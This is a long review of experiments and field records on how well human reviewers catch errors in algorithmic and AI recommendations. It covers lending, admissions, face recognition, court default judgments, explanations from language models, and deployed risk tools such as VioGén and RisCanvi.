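*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination by an AI system, a question closer to the AI Act's purpose. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a system that discriminated or one programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent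 the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, although the professionals' own biases still affected them. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override the system.

The result counts against relying on loan clerks to catch discrimination. This is unsurprising, since a clerk who judges one file at a time cannot see a pattern across files. The experiment does not show how often the professionals would have overridden correct recommendations.

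Reviewers may also intervene in the wrong cases. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, ran an online experiment with 292 people, some of whom could adjust a recommended prediction. These participants were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, cite this result as a reason to doubt that oversight corrects errors. If loan clerks behaved the same way, they might adjust a score 3 points too low and leave one 30 points too low. An average value of d would then overstate the harm the clerks prevent.

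### College admissions with randomly chosen scores

Lee and colleagues ran an experiment during a real admissions round at a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, based on a model's prediction of whether the university would admit the applicant. The researchers had built two models of similar accuracy, trained on slightly different past years, and officers saw the score from one of them, chosen at random. The two models gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants.

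Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, displaying the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gain would have been larger if officers had simply followed the score. The data rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point, but only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so even an effect of that size would have increased their chances by about a quarter.

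The officers also had essays, recommendation letters and information about each applicant's background. The university presented the score as a rough guide for directing attention, and no cut-off depended on it. Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether officers mostly ignored the score or used it while discounting small differences.

An admissions decision has no objectively correct answer, so the experiment measures neither d nor f. Officers who ignore a score avoid its errors but also lose its benefit when it is right. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, even though changing that score had little effect on them. This supports Crenshaw's objection, in the dispute over Colorado's rules, that a decision can agree with a system's output without being influenced by it.

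### False matches in face recognition

Face recognition software calculates how similar the faces in two photographs are and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches, but those that remain are between people who look very much alike.

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, measured how well people catch false matches. They showed false matches from four commercial algorithms to 801 volunteers with no training in face comparison. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs, of which nine showed different people and three showed the same person. To make the task hard, the researchers chose the most similar pairs within each range of thresholds.

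Reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches at the loosest settings and 21% at the strictest. The higher rate is close to the one in five assumed earlier for the stadium's two verifiers. The algorithms were about equally accurate, but the share of errors that reviewers missed varied nearly twofold between them. Some pairs are evidently harder for everyone, so the two verifiers' mistakes would not be independent.

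Stricter settings still leave fewer errors overall, because the software produces far fewer false matches, even though reviewers miss a larger share of them. Suppose the software makes 10 million comparisons between different people. If it wrongly matches one pair in 1,000, it produces 10,000 false matches, and reviewers who miss 8.5% of them leave 850. If it wrongly matches one pair in 100,000, it produces 100 false matches, and reviewers who miss 21% of them leave 21.

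Reviewers in the experiment also wrongly overrode 33% of the true matches, counting "not sure" as a rejection. With a d of 79% and an f of 33%, review would reduce the total number of errors only if more than about 29% of the software's matches were false. The real f may well be lower, because the true matches were also unusually difficult and the large share of different faces may have encouraged people to answer "different". A police force might accept many wrong overrides to avoid arresting the wrong person.

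The reviewers did not know what the algorithm had decided, so the experiment measures whether people can see the errors without automation bias. An officer who has read "match found" on the screen might miss more of them.

### A court task where review with AI worked

The most encouraging results come from debt cases. If a defendant does not respond to a debt lawsuit, the creditor can ask the court for a default judgment. Before granting one, the court must check that the creditor's documents meet the legal requirements. The main court in Los Angeles County sends its staff as many as 30,000 of these requests a year. Its attorneys spend about four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen requirements in files that average 55 pages.

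In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that uses a language model to check each requirement. It recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and highlights the relevant passage in the file. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. With the assistant, students' accuracy on the requirements was 5.3 percentage points higher on average, and they took 26% less time.

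One requirement was that the creditor had documented the date of the last payment and sued within the time limit. Approximate error counts follow from the published rates, for 204 reviews in each group:

| | Defects missed (of 32) | Valid claims wrongly rejected (of 172) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 3 | about 42 | 78% |
| Students with the assistant | 1 | about 23 | 88% |

The assistant alone was 87% accurate on this requirement. Students who used it scored one to three points higher than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements and slightly lower on the other. These differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment does not prove that the students improved on the assistant, but they did not clearly do worse either. The lack of a clear decline is unusual because the assistant outperformed unaided students on every requirement, and Vaccaro and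 colleagues found that human involvement usually worsens performance in such cases.

Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students had judged correctly. The highlighted passages probably explain much of the success, because checking whether a quoted sentence contains a payment date takes only seconds, while finding the date in 55 pages takes much longer.

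Highlighting helps less when a document is missing or when finding the problem requires reasoning across several documents. When the creditor had failed to prove who owned the debt at each stage, students with the assistant missed three of the six defects, the same number as students without it.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Recording a judgement before seeing the system's output has direct support in a lending task. Later in 2019, Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked 1,156 people online to assess defendants and 732 to assess real loans, with 40 cases each. They compared several ways of presenting the model's estimate, again scoring accuracy from 0 to 1:

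| Arrangement | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Model's estimate shown with the case | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Own estimate first, then the model's, then a final answer | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Model's estimate shown, and the real outcome revealed after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Having people make their own estimate before seeing the model's gave the best results of any arrangement that included a person. The gain over simply showing them the model's estimate was small but statistically significant in both tasks. Estimating first also cut by 74% the racial gap in how far people departed from the model. Part of the benefit came from practice, since people who kept comparing their own estimates with the model's made better first estimates than those who never saw the model. Filling in the model's estimate as the default answer made no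 significant difference.

Having people make a judgment before they see a system's output does not guarantee that they look at the evidence again afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms, saw an AI's output and could then revise their ratings. Some changed a rating because the output showed them something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A bank that adopts this procedure should therefore ask clerks what in the file made them change their minds.

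Showing participants the outcomes did harm in both tasks. A borrower either repays or defaults, and after seeing the first result, many participants began to predict 0% or 100%. They misread chance, because an estimate of 20% risk can be sound even if the borrower defaults. Loan officers who see individual defaults without the overall rate could make the same mistake.

Feedback works better when it reveals a clear mistake. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues had people search images for targets, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed a much larger share of the targets when only 1% to 2% of images contained one than when half did. Short retraining sessions with many targets and full feedback helped them stay alert when targets became rare again. This result is the best argument for planting errors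 in a reviewer's work. A bank could mix the altered files suggested earlier for testing clerks into their daily work, then tell them which errors they had missed. The experiments did not involve advice from an AI, though, so the effect on loan clerks remains uncertain.

Training can also expose people to a system's failures. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 participants run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, though still not always enough. A course that only tells reviewers about automation bias is a different remedy, which this experiment does not support, but it is about all that the AI Act's wording on awareness requires.

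Some evidence suggests that accountability also helps. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. What people answer for probably matters a good deal, since a clerk who has to justify every override of the system, but never has to justify accepting its output, has a reason to accept it.

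Other proposals have less evidence behind them. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) lists safeguards that the mammography study's lead author suggested, including accountability and displaying the system's confidence. The study tested none of them. Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference to results.

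### Why some reviewers succeed

Independent evidence helps most when a reviewer can check it quickly and it settles the question, as a payment date in a court file does. A mammogram is also independent evidence, but radiologists have to interpret it, and a wrong suggestion from the system can affect their interpretation. Payslips can quickly show the loan clerk that the income in the model is wrong. But the clerk has to judge whether someone's job is secure, and will probably correct fewer errors of that kind.

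How well reviewers catch errors depends partly on their skill relative to the system's, as the bird photographs, the brain scans and the pooled results all suggest. The banks and benefits offices that most want automation may have the least skilled reviewers available. The difficulty of the check also matters. The law students were less accurate than the court assistant but could still recognise many of its mistakes, because checking a quotation is easier than doing the whole task. A bank should therefore test its clerks on the specific errors they are supposed to catch.

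Errors were also far more common in several experiments than they would be in a good deployed system. The mammography suggestions were wrong in 30% of the main cases, and 75% of the face pairs showed different people. The court assistant was wrong on 2% to 13% of decisions, depending on the requirement. If people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, as the search experiments found, a d measured in a laboratory will tend to be too high for an office where the system is wrong in one file out of 100.

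Clerks in such an office may also hear about defaults but not about wrongful refusals. Over time this could teach them to distrust high scores and accept low ones, when a wrongly refused applicant needs them to question a low score.

### What the laboratory leaves out

The default-judgment project allows an unusually direct comparison between an experiment and real court decisions. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 cases in which a creditor had requested a default judgment. The court granted all 92 requests, although six cases had defects that should have prevented a default judgment, such as a lawsuit filed too late. In the experiment, students without AI rejected 73% of the defective cases they reviewed.

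The students had up to ten minutes, compared with about four for the court's attorneys, as well as an explicit checklist and no queue. Their legal knowledge was no better than the attorneys'. Few of the experiments described here included a daily quota or a manager who counts finished files, so most cannot show how much accuracy reviewers would lose under such pressure. If clerks check payslips in ten-minute reviews but skip them in three-minute ones, a d measured at ten minutes will not predict what happens in an office that allows three.

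In most experiments, participants face no extra work or risk when they override the system. In an office, a clerk who overrides the score may have to write a justification, get a supervisor's approval and take the blame if the loan defaults. Accepting the score is quicker and safer, which would lower both f and d, so the total number of errors could rise or fall.

Experiments can also underestimate reviewers. The volunteers who compared faces had only two photographs, whereas a police officer can check whether the suspect was in another city. A loan clerk can call an applicant's employer or ask for a missing document. Participants in online experiments had no colleagues to consult and lacked the months of experience with a system that might have taught them where it tends to fail.

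Experiments with real cases, like the bank's own records, lack outcomes for people who were refused loans or release. Green and Chen could score participants only on granted loans and released defendants, so their results provide little evidence about refused applicants, who are the most likely to ask for a review.

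## Experiments on giving reviewers explanations

Several laws are based on the assumption that people oversee a system better when they know why it produced an output. Colorado requires that reviewers have the principal factors behind a score, and the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving some people only a system's output and others the same output with an explanation.

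### Agreement, accuracy and the rejection of errors

An explanation can change how often people agree with the system, how often their final decisions are right, and how often they reject a wrong output. These three results can move in different directions. Suppose clerks review 100 loan recommendations, of which 80 are right:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 64 | 72 |
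| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 20) | 8 | 4 |
| Agreement with the system (of 100) | 76 | 88 |
| Correct final decisions (of 100) | 72 | 76 |

The clerks become more accurate but catch half as many errors. They would have made 80 correct decisions by accepting everything, so the explanations have mainly made them copy more. This would look like a success in an experiment that measured only final accuracy.

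Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) report in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in many early experiments, explanations improved people's accuracy, but the AI alone was more accurate still. They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, and recruited 1,626 participants. Participants classified beer and book reviews as positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words or a short argument.

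On the beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate. They reached 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of that answer. Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. When the AI was wrong, explaining its answer lowered people's accuracy on the beer reviews and the test questions but raised it on the book reviews, possibly because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes there. Having experts write the explanations for the reviews did not significantly improve the results.

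### Transparent models and unusual cases

When people can read a model directly, they can see exactly how it makes predictions, but this does not necessarily help a reviewer notice its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most of them with a model's help. The model's predictions were the same for everyone, but some participants saw its formula and others did not. The formula used either two or eight features of the apartment.

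People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. They did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, although following them would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because its formula added $350,000 per bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this price less than those who could not. The researchers suspected that the extra figures distracted people from the odd layout. The difference essentially disappeared when the researchers added a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. It was also absent in an experiment where people had estimated every price before they saw the model.

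A bank may still want an interpretable model so that its notices are accurate, but its clerks may benefit more from a warning that an applicant is unusual than from a full list of coefficients.

### Clinicians and biased predictions

Professionals can also miss errors that an explanation should expose. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues on patients with acute respiratory failure. The 457 participating clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They were 73% accurate without AI. They then saw predictions from a standard model and from a deliberately biased one, and about half of them also received explanations based on the chest X-ray:

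| Predictions | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, and the difference was not statistically significant. Jabbour's reason is that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". A highlighted region on an X-ray shows where the model found its evidence, but the clinician still has to know whether that region supports the diagnosis.

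Other medical studies have mixed results. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* includes 13 studies on performance, of which five found that explanations helped, six found no effect and two found harm. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, one of the more favourable experiments, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with AI predictions alone and 82.7% when explanations were added, though 20 of them did worse with explanations. In another experiment, AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant. The review that reports this result, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight of its papers (15.7%) as having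 a low risk of bias.

The gains among dermatologists suggest that explanations can help. But average accuracy can rise because doctors accept more correct predictions, so the gains don't show that doctors became better at catching wrong ones.

### Making people think before they see the advice

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people use explanations better if the software makes them think first. The 199 participants had to find the ingredient that contributed the most carbohydrates to a meal and choose a replacement. A simulated AI gave suggestions that were right 75% of the time. Some versions of the software showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, while others forced people to think about the problem, for example by making them wait for the suggestion.

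| Participants who found the right ingredient | No AI | Explained suggestion | Explained suggestion with forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forced thinking more than tripled people's success rate when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse than those who had never seen its suggestion. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that people also accepted fewer correct suggestions.

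People who trusted the AI more did worse on the questions it got wrong. A bank that lets its clerks choose the screen they trust most could therefore end up with one that makes errors harder to catch.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models usually attach an explanation to their answers, whether or not the answers are right. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers, together with an AI's response. Half of the responses were wrong. The researchers varied whether a response included an explanation, links to sources, or both. Because there were only two possible answers, the published rates give d and f directly:

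| Response included | Wrong answers rejected (d) | Right answers rejected (f) | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | 21.8% | 32.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% | 51.5% |

Participants who accepted every AI answer would have been right 50% of the time. Explanations alone improved people's accuracy, but it stayed below 50%, and people rejected fewer wrong answers. With sources, people were slightly more accurate than the AI, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. People rejected a smaller share of wrong answers when an explanation was added to the sources.

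People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. One contradictory explanation said that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

In Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, high school graduates judged answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Half of the answers were wrong. The published rates imply the following results for three of the five groups:

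| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | about 47% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | about 42% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | about 53% |

Each group had only 25 people, so the differences in the last column could be due to chance, but they suggest why a one-sided explanation is a poor tool for oversight. A fourth group read the model's full reasoning and was as accurate overall as the group that read both sides, but mainly because it accepted more of the right answers.

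On tasks closer to credit scoring, *From Text to Trust* (2025) added a language model's analysis to another AI's predictions about people's income and reoffending. The analysis did not significantly change participants' accuracy or how often they accepted wrong predictions, whether they saw it all at once or piece by piece.

### Explanations that people can check

The most successful experiments used explanations that made the answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the ease of accepting its output. Their five experiments, with 731 participants, used mazes with four possible exits and a simulated AI that was usually 80% accurate.

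In small mazes, highlighting the AI's proposed path made no difference, because people could easily find the exit themselves. In the largest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the path was highlighted. Writing out the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") did not help, because the list took too much effort to follow. When the software also changed the colour of the path after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong answer. Paying people 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze also made them more careful.

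This was an unusually favourable test, because the path shown with every wrong answer visibly went through a wall. Explanations in practice often have no such obvious flaw. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) points out that an explanation can faithfully describe how a model reached an incorrect output without leading anyone to reject that output.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, used the same idea to explain the conflicting results. They listed 29 tasks from earlier experiments and asked whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five where it did, people with AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. They failed to outperform both in 21 of the other 24, including a lending task from Green and Chen's work. In the remaining three, they outperformed both, but they also did so without explanations. Fok and Weld classified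 the explanations themselves and already knew the results, so the list illustrates their theory more than it tests it.

People seem to want the underlying evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdicts on factual claims. They could open two documents behind each verdict on the same screen, and 64% opened both for every claim. Participants reported using this evidence more often than the AI's verdict, confidence or explanation. In an early trial without a time limit, participants often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI. That may be a drawback for a fact-checking tool, but an appeals officer arguably should start with the documents.

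### The misread payslip

Suppose an applicant's payslip shows a monthly income of €2,400, but the bank's software reads it as €1,400. The applicant receives a failing score, and the clerk could see either of two explanations:

- **A list of weights:** "Income lowered the score by 12 points, credit history by 7 and card balance by 4."
- **A pointer to the evidence:** "Monthly income: €1,400, from the May payslip on page 6", next to an image of that line.

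The list may be faithful to the model's calculation, and it looks reasonable because a low income should lower the score. The clerk will find the mistake only if they suspect the income is wrong and search the file for the payslip. If that takes five minutes and the office allows three per file, many clerks will accept the score.

With the pointer, the clerk compares two numbers and sees the mistake within seconds. The pointer doesn't show how much income mattered, but the clerk can tell that the score is unreliable without knowing that.

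This works for errors of fact. If the software reads the payslip correctly but the model scores people with short credit histories too low, every pointer will lead to a correct document, and the clerk may become more confident in a bad score. No page in the file can show whether the applicant will repay. In such cases, the clerk needs a warning like the one in the apartment experiment, for example that the model was trained on few borrowers with a history this short.

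### Whether explanations help the people affected

Unlike the participants in most of these experiments, applicants know their own income, have a strong reason to find an error, and see the explanation only after the decision. An applicant who reads "we used a monthly income of €1,400" can tell if the figure is wrong without opening a file.

Some evidence suggests that explanations can prompt people without expertise to reconsider their answers. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people interpreted radiology reports with an AI's help. In some tasks where both their first answer and the AI's prediction were wrong, they switched to the right answer after seeing the explanation for that prediction. They were not patients contesting a diagnosis, however, so little can be inferred from this about appeals.

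The experiment by Kim and colleagues gives a less encouraging sign. They asked participants whether they would be likely to ask a follow-up question:

| Response included | After a right answer | After a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | 71% | 65% |
| Explanation | 28% | 28% |
| Sources | 34% | 47% |

Explanations made people much less inclined to ask follow-up questions, and the effect was the same whether the answer was right or wrong. Sources also made people less inclined to ask, but the effect was smaller when the answer was wrong. If refused applicants reacted the same way, a fluent letter explaining the refusal could discourage justified appeals as much as hopeless ones.

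That remains a guess, because a refused loan has personal consequences that a quiz question lacks. None of the experiments described here measured whether applicants who receive better explanations appeal more often, or whether they win. To find out, a bank or regulator could randomly send refused applicants different versions of a notice, then have independent reviewers check a sample of all the refusals. Counting appeals alone would not be enough, since fewer appeals could mean that applicants understood a correct decision or that they gave up on challenging a wrong one.

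### One document for the clerk and another for the applicant

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noted that someone investigating why a person was refused a loan may need a different explanation from a manager who uses the model to make decisions. The same applies to the applicant and the reviewer:

| Content | Use to the reviewer | Use to the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| The data used, with the source of each item | Allows a quick check against the file | Allows a check against facts the applicant already knows |
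| A warning about unusual cases | Shows which scores need more attention | Gives grounds for an appeal |
| Arguments for and against the score | May counter the pull of a one-sided explanation | Shows which points are open to dispute |
| The principal reasons for refusal | Can make a wrong score look convincing | Show what to contest |
| A change that would have led to approval | Does not show whether the score was right | Shows one possible way to qualify |

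Both readers can use the data and their sources, so a bank could produce that part once. The rest is harder to combine because the reviewer has to question a decision that the notice justifies. An appeals officer who starts with the refusal letter reads a one-sided argument for the decision before reviewing it.

The officer should therefore record a provisional view before seeing the score and its principal factors. This order worked best in Green and Chen's lending experiment. Supplying the factors then would probably still satisfy Colorado's requirement.

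## Records of human review in deployed systems

Offices that use a system for real decisions usually record how often staff change its output (the override rate), but not whether the changes were right.

### What an override rate leaves out

In the notation of the break-even condition, the override rate is e × d + (1 − e) × f. It adds the errors that reviewers correct to the correct outputs that they wrongly change, so very different offices can have the same rate. In each of these hypothetical offices, clerks review 10,000 cases and override 500:

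| Office | Errors by the model | Errors corrected | Errors created | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, attentive clerks | 500 | 400 | 100 | 200 |
| Poor model, clerks who override only obvious errors | 2,000 | 450 | 50 | 1,600 |
| Poor model, clerks who override at random | 2,000 | 100 | 400 | 2,300 |

To tell these offices apart, an observer needs to know how the cases turned out or to have a set of cases that the office knows the system got wrong. Logs of which documents reviewers opened, and for how long, would also help.

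A sudden change in a tool's recommendations can also help show whether reviewers judge cases for themselves. In June 2017, a risk tool used in US immigration detention stopped recommending release. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, and supervisors more often overruled officers who chose release. Officers who judged each case for themselves would have disagreed with the tool far more often than before, unless the people in custody had become much more dangerous that month.

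### Systems whose output staff almost never change

RisCanvi estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend or become violent, and prison staff use it when they decide on leave and parole. Psychologists, social workers and others enter the data, and about 100 validators then decide whether the resulting risk level is right. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, published about eleven years after the tool's 2009 launch, quotes a justice official who said the validators agree with the algorithm at least 95% of the time.

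The tool's accuracy does not explain this agreement. Dribia Data Research's audit of the algorithm, *Informe Tiresias* (2024), used data on people who left prison in 2015. On the full 43-item assessment, the algorithm had rated 81% of those who later reoffended as low or medium risk. It had rated only 6% of those who did not reoffend as high risk, because its cut-offs keep false alarms rare.

But the validators may have had no better information. A person's file may contain nothing that points to a crime two years later. The computer scientist Carlos Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied the tool for years, considers it about as accurate as human experts. If he is right, more overrides might not have reduced errors.

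**VioGén** scores the risk that a man who has attacked his partner will do so again, and Spanish police base their protection measures on the score. Officers can raise the score manually. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) reports a 2014 study in which they kept the automatic score in 95% of cases. Ten years later, officials gave about the same figure for a New York Times investigation, which appeared in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

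According to the same investigation, 14% of women with a low score and 8% of those with a negligible one later reported new violence. A judicial review of 98 killings found that 55 of the women had one of these two scores. The review's figure is shocking but hard to use, because it leaves out the women with the same scores who came to no harm. Careful officers should be fairly quick to raise scores, because wrongly raising one wastes police time, while leaving a dangerous case at low risk may lead to a death.

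The digital rights group Eticas also reported the 95% figure in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. According to a report on that audit in the AI Incident Database, officers raise scores even less often when they feel overworked. This suggests that workload affects their decisions, since the tool does not become more accurate when officers are busy. The evidence for this is thin, however. Spain's interior ministry objected that the audit rested on 31 interviews, against more than five million risk evaluations, according to another report in the database. The government has since changed the programme, according to Spain in English's *Spain overhauls 'VioGén' programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (2025), so these rates describe earlier versions.

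An accepted score can also influence the next person who decides. VioGén sends its scores to prosecutors and judges. In 2018 a judge let a father keep seeing his children, partly because the police had estimated a low risk, and seven months later he killed them.

**Poland's profiling system**, which job centres used from 2014 to 2019, sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could apply for. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) cites ministry data from 2015 showing that counsellors changed the computer's result in 0.58% of cases. Of the counsellors, 49.3% had done so at least once, so many knew how to override the system but seldom did.

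Working conditions discouraged counsellors from changing profiles. A counsellor who changed one had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. In 2014, each counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people on average. Interviews that December lasted an average of 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to fill in. Staff also feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work. Staff there still accepted its results, so a low override rate does not show that reviewers trust a system.

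The Polish rate also understates how much staff influenced the results. Counsellors chose which of the preset answers to tick, and the list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness. Some counsellors ticked "too much competition" for homeless people instead. Counsellors in one office made sure homeless people were put in the group with the least support, whatever their score. A loan clerk who wants a different result could similarly adjust an input, and the bank's log would show no override.

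Override rates are higher in some systems. Staff in Canada's prison service depart from its custody rating scale in about a quarter of cases, according to a statement in Parliament recorded by openparliament.ca (2023). For Black offenders, staff chose a lower security level than the scale in 16% of cases and a higher one in 9%. These figures show that staff use their discretion, but they don't measure the quality of those decisions.

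### Call screeners who saw wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced evidence about human review that override rates don't provide. Call screeners at the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. For some time the system miscalculated some of its inputs, for example by returning zero for items in a family's history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores screeners had seen and the decisions they had made. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

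The screeners did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but afterwards their choices followed the risk scores more closely. They also noticed many scores that were too low, as the results for displayed scores between 11 and 15 show:

| Displayed score | Reports investigated | Investigated reports that led to services for the family |
|---|---|---|
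| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

If the screeners had followed the score, they would have investigated both groups equally often. The last column suggests they were right to treat the groups differently, although the decision to provide services is another worker's judgement and does not prove that a child was in danger.

The results are weaker for scores that were too high. The system marked the highest-risk reports for mandatory investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close one. Screeners still closed 34% of all marked reports. They could recognize mistaken marks to some extent, closing 43% of the reports marked by mistake, but they investigated the other 57%. Among reports with lower scores, screeners departed from the score about as often whether or not it was inflated.

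Most of the miscalculated scores were close to the correct ones, so the study does not show how screeners would handle a system that was usually badly wrong. It also treats the recalculated score as the right answer, though that score is only a better estimate.

According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a 2022 study of the same county by Cheng and colleagues found that decisions based on the tool alone would have been racially biased, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding the tool. By contrast, in a later child protection field experiment, *Better Together?* (2025), workers with access to a risk score investigated low-risk Black children less disproportionately than workers without one.

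The findings are compatible, because people and software can each correct some of the other's bias. But a smaller gap between groups does not necessarily mean fewer errors, since workers could narrow it by investigating more white children who are safe. A full evaluation would need d and f for each group.

### Judges who depart from recommendations

American judges override risk tools far more often than the Spanish police or the Polish counsellors did. It is hard to measure whether the judges are right to do so, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk tools, describes a way to reduce this problem when courts assign cases to judges at random.

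Suppose a court randomly assigns 100 defendants to each of two judges. The stricter judge releases 60, of whom 9 miss court or commit another crime. The more lenient judge releases 80, of whom 15 do. Because the two groups are similar, the 20 extra releases account for about 6 of the 15 failures, a rate of 30%. This is an estimate for the people whom only the stricter judge detains, and researchers have to make assumptions about those whom every judge detains.

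Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, applied methods of this kind to bail decisions in an American city. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and most did no better than if they had picked cases at random. The working-paper version adds that the remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

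Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the better judges were less likely than the weaker ones to release defendants who faced violent charges or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, which predicts misconduct poorly. Both groups had information that the algorithm lacked, but only the better judges picked out the useful part. The sample had 62 judges, so the pattern is only suggestive.

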